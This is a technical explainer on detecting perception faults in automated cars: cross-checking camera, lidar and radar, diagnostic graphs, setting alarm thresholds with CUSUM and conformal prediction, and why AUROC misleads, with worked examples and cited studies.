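A pedestrian the camera network misses still reflects laser pulses and radio waves. If the lidar finds something solid where the camera network reports empty road, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can detect the disagreement without any confidence score. It can also compare successive frames from one sensor, or the outputs of two networks that interpret the same image.

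### What each sensor measures

Comparisons are most useful between sensors that fail for different reasons. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed what goes wrong in cameras, lidars and radars. These are the main differences:

| Sensor | What it measures | What blinds or misleads it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and color in each direction; software has to infer distance | Darkness, glare, fog, drops or dirt on the lens |
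| Lidar | Distance, usually from the travel time of laser pulses | Fog, rain, snow, dirt on its window, surfaces that absorb light, pulses from other lidars |
| Radar | Distance, speed and direction, from reflected radio waves | Echoes that bounce off several surfaces and create ghost objects, other radars, water or dirt on its cover |

Low sun can blind a camera without affecting the radar. A guardrail that produces a ghost car in the radar data still appears as a guardrail in the camera image.

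### The disagreement test

Before comparing measurements, the software has to align the sensors' clocks and coordinates. When the vehicle is moving at 20 m/s, two measurements of a stopped car's relative position taken 0.05 seconds apart differ by 1 m, so the software corrects the older one for the distance traveled since. It also converts all positions into one coordinate system. An error of 1 degree in a sensor's assumed direction shifts the measured position of an object 40 m away about 0.7 m sideways.

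Engineers often calibrate sensors in pairs, but *Online Target-less Radar-LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Calibration via Joint Optimization* (2026) points out that separate calibrations can contradict one another. For example, the camera-lidar and lidar-radar results may together imply a different camera-radar alignment from the one measured directly. Calibrating all three sensors together cut the rotation error between radar and camera by about 65% compared with an existing method.

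Next, the software matches the objects the sensors report, usually by choosing the pairs with the smallest total distance between them. An unmatched object means that one sensor missed a real object or the other reported one that doesn't exist. Matching can hide errors. If the lidar detects only the left of two pedestrians and the radar only the right, the software may pair them and report a small position error instead of two misses.

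For each matched pair, the software computes the disagreement:

d² = (z₁ − z₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two measured distances, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the sensors' errors. The variances add up because the errors are assumed to be independent, a rule explained in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Suppose the lidar measures 40.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the radar measures 41.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.3 m:

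d² = 1.0² / (0.01 + 0.09) = 10

If both sensors are working and their errors follow a bell curve, d² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. According to the University of York's *Chi-Squared Percentage Points*, d² then exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time and 10.83 only 0.1% of the time. A d² of 10 therefore raises an alarm at the 1% limit but not at the 0.1% limit.

With ten matched objects and 10 frames a second, the car makes 100 comparisons a second. The 1% limit would produce a false alarm every second on average, and the 0.1% limit one every 10 seconds. One remedy is to raise an alarm only if the disagreement persists. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a detector that labels a robot "suspect" after a set number of consecutive failed tests and declares a fault only after more consecutive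 failures. It declares no new faults while its estimate is too uncertain.

The formula measures how unlikely a disagreement is, not how dangerous it is. A difference of 1 m is harmless to a car that tolerates 10 m of error in distance. But if the camera's distance estimate has a standard deviation of 5 m, a 10 m difference from the lidar's estimate scores only 4, which passes at both limits. An engineer also needs a fixed limit in meters, based on the tolerated error.

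Healthy sensors can fail the test if its assumptions about their errors are wrong. *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (2019) shows that a time delay shifts the average difference away from zero, which the test doesn't allow for. In the example, an uncorrected clock error of 0.05 seconds would explain the whole 1 m difference between lidar and radar.

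### Checks over time and between tasks

If a car moves 2 m between frames, a stationary object 40 m ahead should be 38 m ahead in the next frame. If it appears at 45 m or vanishes, perception has probably failed, unless something has moved in front of it. Many trackers make this comparison with a Kalman filter, which predicts each measurement and calculates how much the actual one should typically differ, so the chi-square test can be used with a single sensor.

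Passing this test doesn't prove that the estimate is accurate. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) describes a simulated tracker that locates drones from mobile network signals. A comparison with the drones' true positions showed that the tracker was overconfident, even though its average test score of 0.55, against an expected value of 3, suggested that it was too cautious.

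Checks over time can also cover labels. Antonante and colleagues give an example from earlier research, in which a detector that labels an object a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 should still label it a cyclist, with a probability above 0.6, in each of the next five frames (half a second at 10 frames a second). Other checks help diagnose the problem. *Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* (2022) describes a method that separately scores a tracker's assumptions about measurement noise, missed detections and false detections.

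These checks miss objects that the detector never finds. They also miss constant errors, such as a camera that places everything half a meter too far left.

Checks between tasks compare different interpretations of the same scene. Suppose one network estimates the depth of each pixel and another labels it "road," "person" or "car." At a pedestrian's outline, the depth should jump and the label should change. If the depth jumps from 15 m to 40 m in the middle of an area labeled "road," one of the networks is probably wrong. A monitor can count the places where the depth jumps but the label doesn't change within a few pixels.

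The comparison needs exceptions, because only the label changes at a lane marking, and only the depth changes where one parked car is in front of another. It also fails when a pedestrian blends into the background so well that both networks miss the pedestrian.

### Finding the sensor that is wrong

A disagreement between two sensors can show that something is wrong, but not which sensor is at fault. A third sensor can identify the faulty one by majority vote if it is precise enough. Suppose the lidar measures an object's distance as 40.0 m and the radar measures it as 41.0 m. A camera estimate of 40.5 m with a standard deviation of 3 m is consistent with both, so it can't identify the faulty one. The same camera may be much more useful for deciding whether there is an object at all.

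Satellite navigation is an engineering precedent for detecting faults by comparing redundant measurements. A receiver needs signals from four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and its clock error. With a fifth, it can detect a fault when the measurements contradict one another. With a sixth, it can leave out each satellite in turn and find the faulty one by checking which omission makes the rest agree. Aviation receivers also calculate how large an undetected position error could be with the satellites in view, and warn the pilot if that error would be too large for the current phase of flight.

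A car could likewise warn when too few sensors cover part of the road for their measurements to be cross-checked. But cross-checking is harder in a car than in a satellite receiver, because the car's software must work out which measurements belong to the same object, whereas each satellite signal identifies its source. A neural network's errors also don't follow a simple bell curve.

Antonante and colleagues extended voting to a whole perception system with a "diagnostic graph." The graph links each possible failure, such as "the camera detector misses an object," to the tests it could affect. The software then looks for the smallest set of failures that explains the test results. If the lidar and radar agree with each other but not with the camera, the smallest explanation is one camera failure.

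A probabilistic version learns how often each test catches a failure and how often it raises a false alarm. It then searches for the most probable set of failures, and may classify a failed test as a false alarm.

The researchers also examined how many simultaneous failures the tests can identify. They call a graph κ-diagnosable if the test results always reveal exactly which failures are present, provided there are no more than κ of them. Suppose there are N possible failures, and each test compares two of them and is unreliable only when both are present. The graph is κ-diagnosable if it meets three conditions, which come from research on computers with many processors:

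- κ is at most (N − 1)/2.
- At least κ tests cover each possible failure.
- For every whole number q from 0 to κ − 1, any group of N − 2κ + q failures shares tests with more than q failures outside the group.

With two sensors that can each fail in one way, (N − 1)/2 is 0.5, so the tests can't identify even one failure. Three sensors compared in pairs meet all the conditions for identifying one failure (κ = 1). Identifying two simultaneous failures takes at least five sensors. Adding comparisons between successive moments never lowers the number of identifiable failures and can raise it, as *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) also found.

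### The simulator tests

Antonante and colleagues tested the method in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The car had detectors for camera, lidar and radar, and a fusion program that combined their results. The monitor compared every pair of these four outputs for missed or falsely detected objects, position errors of at least 2.5 m, and wrong labels, for a total of 18 tests.

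The graph could identify any five simultaneous failures if the tests always caught a failure, and any three if a test could pass when both outputs were wrong. If a test could pass despite any failure, there was no such guarantee. Tests of this last kind are the easiest to build.

The scenarios included a hidden pedestrian, an overturned truck and two turkeys, at different times of day and in rain and fog. The table shows how accurately four methods identified failures, both in the outputs and in the programs that produced them:

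| Method | All failures | Outputs | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable explanation | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% |
| Blame the less reliable source | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Smallest explanation | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| Blame everything the failed test covers | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% |

The second method used a fixed ranking with radar first, then fusion, lidar and camera, and it came within a percentage point of the best overall result. These accuracies overstate how well the monitor finds failures, because they count every absent failure that it doesn't report as a correct result. The probabilistic method found only 67% of the failures, although 85% of those it reported were real. Raising an alarm after any failed test was about as good (89%) as the probabilistic method (88%) at detecting that some output was wrong, without identifying which.

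In a separate scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera didn't, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar missed it too, so no test failed and the alarm stopped until the deer came back into the radar's view. The researchers suggest that the monitor should account for objects that leave a sensor's view, since they have probably not disappeared. In ten more runs in varied light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

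### Diagnosis with one sensor, and voting on a real car

Some robots can't carry extra sensors. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that predicts what a set of checks would show under each possible fault, then compares the predictions with the actual results. If the results fit several faults, the robot moves in a way that should tell them apart.

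A bright patch in a car's camera image might be dirt on the lens or glare. Suppose both are equally likely, and that when the car turns, dirt stays in the same pixels 95% of the time and glare 10% of the time. If the patch does not move when the car turns, the probability of dirt rises to about 90% (0.95/1.05).

The researchers simulated a spacecraft with one camera near an asteroid. The camera's possible faults were fast apparent motion, a damaged lens and extreme lighting. Every method they compared, including simple thresholds, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds. Only the method that chose informative movements identified the mild ones. This method assumes that only one fault occurs at a time and that engineers have listed it in advance. A car in traffic also has much less freedom to move to diagnose a fault.

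*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a voting monitor installed on a Volkswagen ID.3. A majority of independent perception models has to confirm each object before the car uses it. The monitor compares only objects in a "safe zone" around the car, which depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance, so a disagreement about a distant parked car doesn't cause an alarm.

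In a parking lot, the researchers placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the ID.3's path. The camera model labeled it a truck, while the lidar model recorded some points but recognized no vehicle. Only two models were running, so there was no majority to determine which was right, and the monitor triggered an emergency stop when the box entered the safe zone. The researchers reported no rates of missed faults or false alarms. The full design can also switch to a backup perception path, which they have not yet tested.

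### When sensors fail together

Like an ensemble of networks, voting sensors protect the car only if they rarely fail together. Suppose each of three sensors misses an object 1% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same object one time in a million. Now suppose heavy rain falls 0.1% of the time, and each sensor then independently misses half of all objects. All three miss 12.5% of objects in the rain, which adds 125 joint misses per million objects overall. The rain makes a joint miss more than 100 times as likely but barely changes each sensor's own miss rate.

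These numbers are invented, but Possenti and colleagues list rain as a fault for all three sensors. Rain scatters light, weakens radio waves and leaves water on the radar's cover. Radar usually works much better in bad weather than the other two, so in practice their faults overlap only partly.

Sensors can also share a calibration error. If a bent roof rack turns the camera and lidar by the same 1 degree, they still agree with each other, but both misplace an object 40 m away by more than the 0.5 m of sideways error the car can tolerate. Comparing them with a radar mounted in the bumper would reveal the error.

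Shared gaps in training labels are harder to notice. If people overlooked the same objects when labeling the training data for two different kinds of sensor, the systems trained on that data can make the same mistakes, as members of an ensemble can.

### When healthy sensors disagree

Sensors can also disagree when they are all working correctly. A roof-mounted lidar may detect a pedestrian behind a parked car that blocks the front radar. Antonante and colleagues therefore compared only areas that both sensors could cover, within 5 m of a drivable lane. Identifying those areas requires accounting for objects that block the view as well as each sensor's viewing angle and range.

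Sensors can't vote on a property that only one of them can detect. A camera can detect whether a traffic light is red, but lidar and radar can't. They can only check whether something solid stands where the camera detects a traffic light.

### Fusion that hides a conflict

A monitor has to compare the sensors before the software combines their measurements. The standard formula weights each measurement by one over its variance. In the example, the lidar's 40.0 m gets nine times the weight of the radar's 41.0 m, and the combined estimate is 40.1 m. Its standard deviation is 0.095 m, which is smaller than either sensor's own, even though the two disagree.

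If the radar had measured 60 m, the combined estimate would be 42 m, still with a standard deviation of 0.095 m. The uncertainty formula uses only the sensors' assumed noise, not the difference between their measurements. A planner that receives only the combined estimate cannot detect the 20 m conflict.

Many trackers instead discard any measurement too far from their prediction, a step called gating. This protects the estimate from bad readings, but *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that it also makes the remaining measurements look more consistent than they are. If a faulty radar is badly wrong in 30% of frames and the gate removes all the bad readings, the rest can look normal. A monitor should therefore also count how many measurements the gate rejects. More elaborate fusion methods have a similar problem. Possenti and colleagues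 note that these methods can hide a sensor's degradation without identifying the faulty sensor.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Engineers disagree about whether automated cars need lidar and radar. Supporters of camera-only designs argue that people drive using their eyes, and that roads, signs and signals are designed for vision. Cameras are also cheap and light, and record more detail than the other sensors. Each additional sensor needs calibration, synchronized clocks and cleaning, and introduces its own errors. For example, a false radar detection under a bridge can make a car brake unnecessarily. When sensor readings conflict, the software has to choose which to use, and if it always chooses the camera's, the other sensors are a needless expense.

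Supporters of combining several kinds of sensor reply that people also crash in fog and glare. Lidar measures distance directly, while a neural network infers it from camera images and can be badly wrong about an unfamiliar object. Radar measures speed directly and works in the dark. A camera-only car can still compare overlapping camera views, successive frames and the outputs of different perception tasks, but darkness or dense fog can affect all its cameras at once.

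Conflict between sensors seems a weak reason to remove one. Removing the radar doesn't correct the camera's mistakes, and it leaves the car with less evidence of them. In the deer simulation, only the radar detected the animal. If the car can't determine which sensor is right, it can act as though the obstacle is real, though this will cause some unnecessary braking. That braking is the stronger argument for using only cameras, because frequent false alarms can be dangerous in traffic and may lead engineers to make the monitor less sensitive.

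A second kind of sensor has a clear advantage in detecting perception faults. Whether it makes the car safer also depends on the software and on how the car responds when the sensors disagree. Crash records can't easily settle the question, because companies' cars differ in where they drive and whether a person supervises them. A camera-only car can compensate for poor visibility by slowing down, but only if it recognizes the problem in time. Tesla's monitor failed to do so in the crashes under investigation.

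## Setting the alarm threshold

Any set of detectors needs a threshold to turn its anomaly scores into alarms. Real faults are rare and the monitor makes a decision in every frame, so even a tiny false-positive rate can make nearly every alarm false.

### Base rates

At 10 frames a second, the car processes 36,000 frames an hour. If the monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal frames, it raises 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. If a real perception fault occurs once in 100 hours of driving, there are 3,600 false alarms for each real fault. Even if the monitor catches every fault, an alarm has about a 0.03% chance of being correct.

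In a car that checks 10 frames a second, the usual research threshold, which accepts 95% of normal inputs, would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. If a real fault occurs once every 100 hours, limiting false alarms to one per real fault would require a rate of one in 3.6 million frames. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 hours of driving without a false alarm.

### Requiring several alarms in a row

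A common remedy is to react only after several consecutive alarms. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion. The car would then react to a false alarm about once every 28,000 hours.

But consecutive frames are nearly identical, and a wet patch that reflects the sun may cause false alarms for a second or more. Suppose a false alarm on one frame is followed by another on the next frame 90% of the time. False alarms then come in runs that average 10 frames, so 36 false alarms an hour form only 3.6 runs. About 81% of these runs last at least three frames.

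| Errors in consecutive frames | Reactions to single alarms | Reactions to three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 an hour | One in 28,000 hours |
| In runs averaging 10 frames | 3.6 an hour | 2.9 an hour |

The rule now removes less than a fifth of the interruptions, so an engineer has to count false alarms on recorded drives with the rule in place. Multiplying per-frame rates gives a meaningless answer.

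Errors on real roads come in runs. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) studied programs that predict where other road users will go. The programs' errors switched between a low-error mode and a high-error mode, and the high-error mode made up 6% to 42% of the errors, depending on the program and the data. On highways, errors mostly stayed low, with occasional stretches of high error during maneuvers such as merging.

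Waiting for three alarms in a row also delays the fallback. If the monitor catches every faulty frame, the delay is two frames, during which the car travels 4 m. If it catches each faulty frame with 80% probability, independently of the others, three alarms in a row take 4.8 frames on average, compared with 1.25 for a single alarm. The rule then adds about 0.35 seconds, or 7 m.

### Adding up evidence over time

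A persistence rule treats a score just above the threshold the same as an enormous one. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, instead adds up how strongly each score suggests a fault:

S(t) = max( 0, S(t−1) + ln[ g(s) / f(s) ] )

Here s is the current anomaly score, f is the distribution of scores in normal driving, and g is their distribution during a fault. Scores more typical of a fault raise the sum, and scores more typical of normal driving lower it, but never below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold b.

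Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 in normal driving and 2 during a fault. A frame with score s adds 2s − 2 to the running sum, which averages −2 per frame in normal driving and +2 during a fault. If frames are independent and the alarm sounds when the sum reaches b, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b frames. At 10 frames per second, guaranteeing an average of 100 hours requires b to be about 15.1, and the sum reaches that level about 8 frames, or 0.8 seconds, after a fault begins. A single-frame threshold with the same false alarm rate would be 5. A faulty frame exceeds 5 only 0.13% of the time, so the alarm would take 74 seconds on average.

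In this example, doubling the time between false alarms adds only about a third of a frame to the delay. A weaker signal adds much more. If a fault raises the average score to 1 instead of 2, the delay grows to about 3 seconds, which exceeds the car's 2-second limit. *OT-DETECT* (2026), on detecting attacks on computer-controlled physical systems, proves the same trade-off, in which raising the threshold gives better control of false alarms but weakens the guarantees on delay and missed detections.

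CUSUM also works better when the engineer knows the distributions well. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compared three versions with the same average time to a false alarm. The version with the most complete description of the errors had a delay of 3 samples, and the others had delays of 5 and 8.

Guo and Su gave the low-error and high-error modes separate thresholds. In the two simulations closest to real driving, this cut the average worst-case delay by 30% and 40% compared with ordinary CUSUM. When the mode never changed, the reduction was only 4%. Their method needs the actual prediction error, which a car can measure once the other road users have moved. A perception monitor has to add up anomaly scores instead.

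Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a related test that doesn't require knowing g. For each image, they calculated a p-value, the share of stored normal images with an anomaly score at least as high. They then multiplied together a factor for each frame:

factor = ε × p^(ε − 1)

With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.7, and one of 0.01 gives a factor of 5. Three frames in a row at 0.01 multiply the total by 125, while one strange frame among ordinary ones has little lasting effect. In a simulated emergency braking system, where rain caused errors in the estimated distance, the researchers reported very few false alarms and a delay of less than a second. The test's guarantee, like that of CUSUM, assumes independent frames, so an engineer still has to check the test on real drives.

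### Choosing a threshold for unknown failures

An engineer can usually collect plenty of normal data but can't collect failures that nobody has anticipated. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much this matters. They combined three collections of small images, two networks and four monitoring methods, which gave 24 monitors. Each monitor faced nine threats: three sets of unfamiliar objects, three image changes (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three kinds of deliberate attack. The researchers set each threshold using four different sets of images:

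| Images used to set the threshold | What the engineer knows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | Nothing about future failures |
| Ordinary images and the threat in the test | Exactly what will go wrong |
| Ordinary images and the other eight threats | Only failures that will not occur |
| Ordinary images and all nine threats | The real threat, among many others |

Their first approach was to maximize the F1 score. In 116 of 864 cases, this produced a monitor that rejected every image. They then tried F1 with a better balance of right and wrong answers, and a second measure called the g-mean:

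g-mean = √( share of errors caught × share of correct answers accepted )

Across the 1,728 results from the two measures, thresholds were best when the engineer knew the exact threat. Adding the other eight threats made the thresholds worse, and no better than those set with the eight wrong threats alone. When the engineer did not know the threat, the best choice was to use only ordinary images and maximize the g-mean. The researchers think mixing unrelated threats spreads out the scores of both right and wrong answers, which pushes the threshold away from where it should be.

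These results cast doubt on many published monitors, whose designers tuned and tested them on the same kind of failure. But the g-mean is a poor guide for the example car because it ignores how rare faults are. A monitor that catches 90% of faults and raises false alarms on 10% of normal frames has a g-mean of 0.90. One that catches 60% of faults and raises false alarms on 0.1% of normal frames has a g-mean of only 0.77, although it raises 36 false alarms an hour instead of 3,600.

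Examples of failures can still help if they resemble what the machine will encounter. *SAFECAST* (2026) found that training and calibrating a robot's failure detector on deliberately altered runs can improve its performance when conditions change. Dang and colleagues also suggest trying narrower groups of threats, chosen through a safety analysis. The tool by Azeem and colleagues lets an engineer specify a goal, such as detecting as many blurry images as possible while accepting at least 70% of ordinary ones.

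Another approach starts from costs. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* proposes choosing a number λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. The paper applies it to the boxes an object detector reports, but the same reasoning works for a monitor. If the probability of a fault is p, staying silent has an expected cost of λp and an alarm has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the monitor should raise an alarm when:

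p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 99, the threshold is a 1% chance of a fault. This threshold works only while the probabilities stay calibrated. In the paper's tests of ordinary confidence thresholds, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Lowering the thresholds enough to bring misses back to 20% made the detector report 43 to 117 nonexistent objects per image.

### Calibrating a monitor on recorded faults

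Conformal prediction sets a threshold by ranking a new score among recorded ones, without assuming that scores follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. Sinha and colleagues used it to limit how often a monitor misses a perception fault. Their method has four steps:

1. Record complete runs, including the machine's true state.
2. In each run, find the first frame in which the error leaves the tolerated set E, and store that frame's anomaly score. Runs without a fault contribute no score.
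3. During operation, count how many of the n stored scores are higher than the current one. Call this number k and calculate q = (k + 1)/(n + 1). A random choice breaks any ties.
4. Raise an alarm if q is at most 1 − δ, where δ is the chosen risk.

Suppose there are 99 recorded faults and δ is 4%. The monitor raises an alarm when at most 95 of the stored scores are higher than the current one. If a new fault comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The monitor misses the fault only if its score falls in the lowest four places, which has a 4% chance of happening.

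Using only the first fault in each run avoids the problem of similar frames, because separate runs can be independent even when the frames within them are not. It also suits the purpose, since the machine should already be in its fallback after the first fault. The general bound is:

P(miss) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

Here a miss means the monitor raised no alarm at or before the first fault. TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of recorded faults and the distribution of faults during operation. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

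If conditions have not changed, an engineer who wants a total risk of 5% has to set δ to 5% minus 1/(n + 1). With 19 recorded faults, 1/(n + 1) is already 5%, so δ is zero and the monitor raises an alarm in every frame. A useful monitor therefore needs at least 20 recorded faults. At one fault per 100 hours, the example car would need about 2,000 hours of ordinary driving to collect them, so an engineer would have to seek out difficult conditions or use a simulator.

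The method does not guarantee any limit on the false alarm rate. If the anomaly score is unrelated to perception errors, catching 95% of faults requires raising an alarm in about 95% of all frames.

The guarantee also weakens when conditions change. If the total variation distance (TV) between calibration and deployment conditions is 0.3, a 5% bound on missed faults becomes 35%. Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound TV tightly without further assumptions, so an engineer who calibrates a monitor in rain can't calculate its risk in snow without them. The 5% is also an average across conditions, so the monitor could miss a much larger share of faults in a rare condition such as fog.

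### The aircraft-taxiing test

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on the simulated aircraft that had run off the runway in the rain. They had trained its network on 40,000 images. The new runs started in clear weather, which could worsen at different times and to different degrees. They counted a perception error as a fault if it exceeded 1.3 m in distance from the centerline or 7 degrees in heading. An autoencoder produced the anomaly score. The fallback was to brake to a stop, and the controller always kept a safe stop possible.

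The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 recorded runs, using the true state to trigger the fallback, then tested it on 900 new ones. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every risk level they tried. At a 5% risk level, the false alarm rate (stops in runs with no perception fault) was near zero. At a 10% risk level, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that ended in a fallback would have ended in failure without it, and the other stops were unnecessary.

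The result shows that calibration needs little data when the anomaly score is good. But the test was favorable because calibration and test runs came from the same mix of weather, so TV was zero. Heavy rain and snow also change the whole image, which makes them much easier for an autoencoder to detect than a missed pedestrian.

### Limiting false alarms instead of misses

Conformal prediction can also limit false alarms using only data from normal runs. An engineer takes the highest anomaly score from each run and sets the threshold so that only a small share of these maximums exceed it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on whole runs because the steps within a run are correlated. For the example car, 99 fault-free, hour-long drives are enough to limit false alarms to 1% of such drives. The threshold is then the highest score in all 99 drives, but a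 real fault is not guaranteed to score above it.

This guarantee also depends on stable conditions. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior among the things that can break it. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise limits its guarantee to successful runs in familiar conditions. With enough recorded faults, an engineer can calculate both the threshold that catches enough faults and the one that keeps false alarms rare. If the first is lower than the second, the car needs a better anomaly score.

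### Thresholds that change during operation

When conditions drift, a fixed threshold can become wrong without anyone noticing. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used training data to set detectors to a false alarm rate of 10%, but the rate on test data was 19.4%. The tests covered images, text and documents, not driving.

Letting a detector update itself can be worse. Some detectors store inputs they classify as unfamiliar and compare new inputs with them. If a detector stores a few ordinary inputs by mistake, similar ones score as more anomalous and get stored too. When real anomalies were rare and came in bursts, more than 90% of the stored "anomalies" were ordinary, and the average AUROC fell by 0.163. Balachandran also proved that without labels, no method can always distinguish a harmless change in ordinary inputs from the arrival of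 real anomalies. If 5% of inputs are anomalies and the false alarm limit is 10%, a method that stays within the limit can catch at most 69% of the anomalies in the worst case.

In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) adjusted the threshold of a robot arm's failure monitor after each run labeled successful. For a target false alarm rate of 10%, they raised the threshold by 0.045 after a false alarm and lowered it by 0.005 after a successful run without an alarm. These changes cancel out when one successful run in ten has a false alarm.

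In simulation, the false alarm rate was 8% to 9%, but rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. Failed runs had to be excluded when updating the threshold. When the researchers updated it after every run, correct alarms raised it too, and the share of failures caught fell from 94% to 29%. A car that updated its threshold this way in fog would become less sensitive to real faults just as they became more common.

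The method also requires the outcome of each run, but if the fallback stops the car after an alarm, nobody learns whether it would have crashed. Comparing the camera's estimates with the lidar's after the drive could provide some of the missing labels.

*ASAT* (2025) collects human labels and updates both the anomaly score and the threshold while keeping the false alarm rate below a set limit. Its guarantee assumes correct labels and stable conditions. *WATCH* (2025) describes a sequential test that adapts to mild changes but raises an alarm on severe ones. For a car, this seems safer than adapting to every change, provided engineers decide in advance which changes count as mild.

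### What false alarms cost

The most obvious drawback of false alarms is lost time. If the car stops for two minutes after each of its 2.9 false alarms an hour, it is unavailable almost 10% of the time.

Needless braking can also cause a crash. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 20 m apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react when the car in front brakes. If both cars brake equally hard to a stop, the driver behind needs a gap of at least 30 m, so the cars collide. A gentler response to a doubtful alarm would reduce this risk.

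Frequent false alarms also lead people to weaken or switch off a safety system. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how a Volvo test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Fortune (2018) reported from the preliminary findings that Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior."

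Uber's engineers had also added a feature called action suppression because of false alarms. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*, it held back any planned emergency braking for one second while the car alerted its safety driver. At 39 mph, the car covered about 17 m in that second. The NTSB identified the probable cause of the crash as the safety driver looking at her phone instead of the road, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. On the example car, the same one-second rule would use half of the 2-second time budget.

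## Testing whether a monitor makes the machine safer

Once the example car's monitor has a threshold, the engineer has to find out whether its alarms prevent crashes. Most research papers report a score for how well a monitor sorts individual frames, which is only part of the answer.

### What AUROC measures

The usual metric for a monitor is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of faulty frames caught against the share of normal frames that raise a false alarm, as the alarm threshold falls. The area equals the probability that a random faulty frame gets a higher score from the monitor than a random normal one.

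Two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently in a car. Suppose monitor A scores 80% of faulty frames above every normal frame, but scores the other 20% like normal frames. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Monitor B scores every faulty frame above 90% of normal frames but below the other 10%, perhaps those in tunnels. Its AUROC is also 0.90.

| Normal frames that raise a false alarm | False alarms an hour | Faults A catches | Faults B catches |
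|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36 | 80% | 0% |
| 5% | 1,800 | 81% | 0% |
| 20% | 7,200 | 84% | 100% |

B is better only at false alarm rates that no car could tolerate.

A monitor with a higher AUROC can still raise more false alarms than another that catches the same share of dangerous plans. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors that predict whether a car's planned path will bring it within 1 m of another road user. With one planner, a small neural network had an AUROC of 0.77, while a simple rule that checks the plan against other road users' predicted paths had 0.72. But when each was set to catch 30% of the dangerous plans, 72% of the rule's alarms were correct, compared with 27% of the network's.

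AUROC also ignores how dangerous an error is. It doesn't account for delay, so an alarm on the last frame before impact counts as much as one 2 seconds earlier. It doesn't reflect how errors cluster in time either. A monitor that catches half the frames of every fault catches as many frames as one that catches every frame of half the faults, but the second misses half the faults entirely. Finally, the score is the same whether the car responds to an alarm by slowing gently or by stopping in a tunnel.

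### A perfect detector of unfamiliar input

Many papers score monitors on how well they recognize unfamiliar (OOD) inputs rather than inputs the network gets wrong (OMS inputs). Guérin and colleagues tested how much this matters using new objects, image changes and deliberate attacks, the same kinds of threat that Dang and colleagues later used to test thresholds. They used nine threats for each of three image collections and ran the resulting 27 OOD datasets through two networks.

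They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known labels to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. Then they measured its recall (the share of the network's errors it rejected) and its precision (the share of rejected images on which the network was wrong).

For new objects, precision was 1 by definition, because a network can't correctly name an object it has no category for. But median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these tests the monitor missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar images. With image changes and attacks, recall was even lower, and precision dropped sharply.

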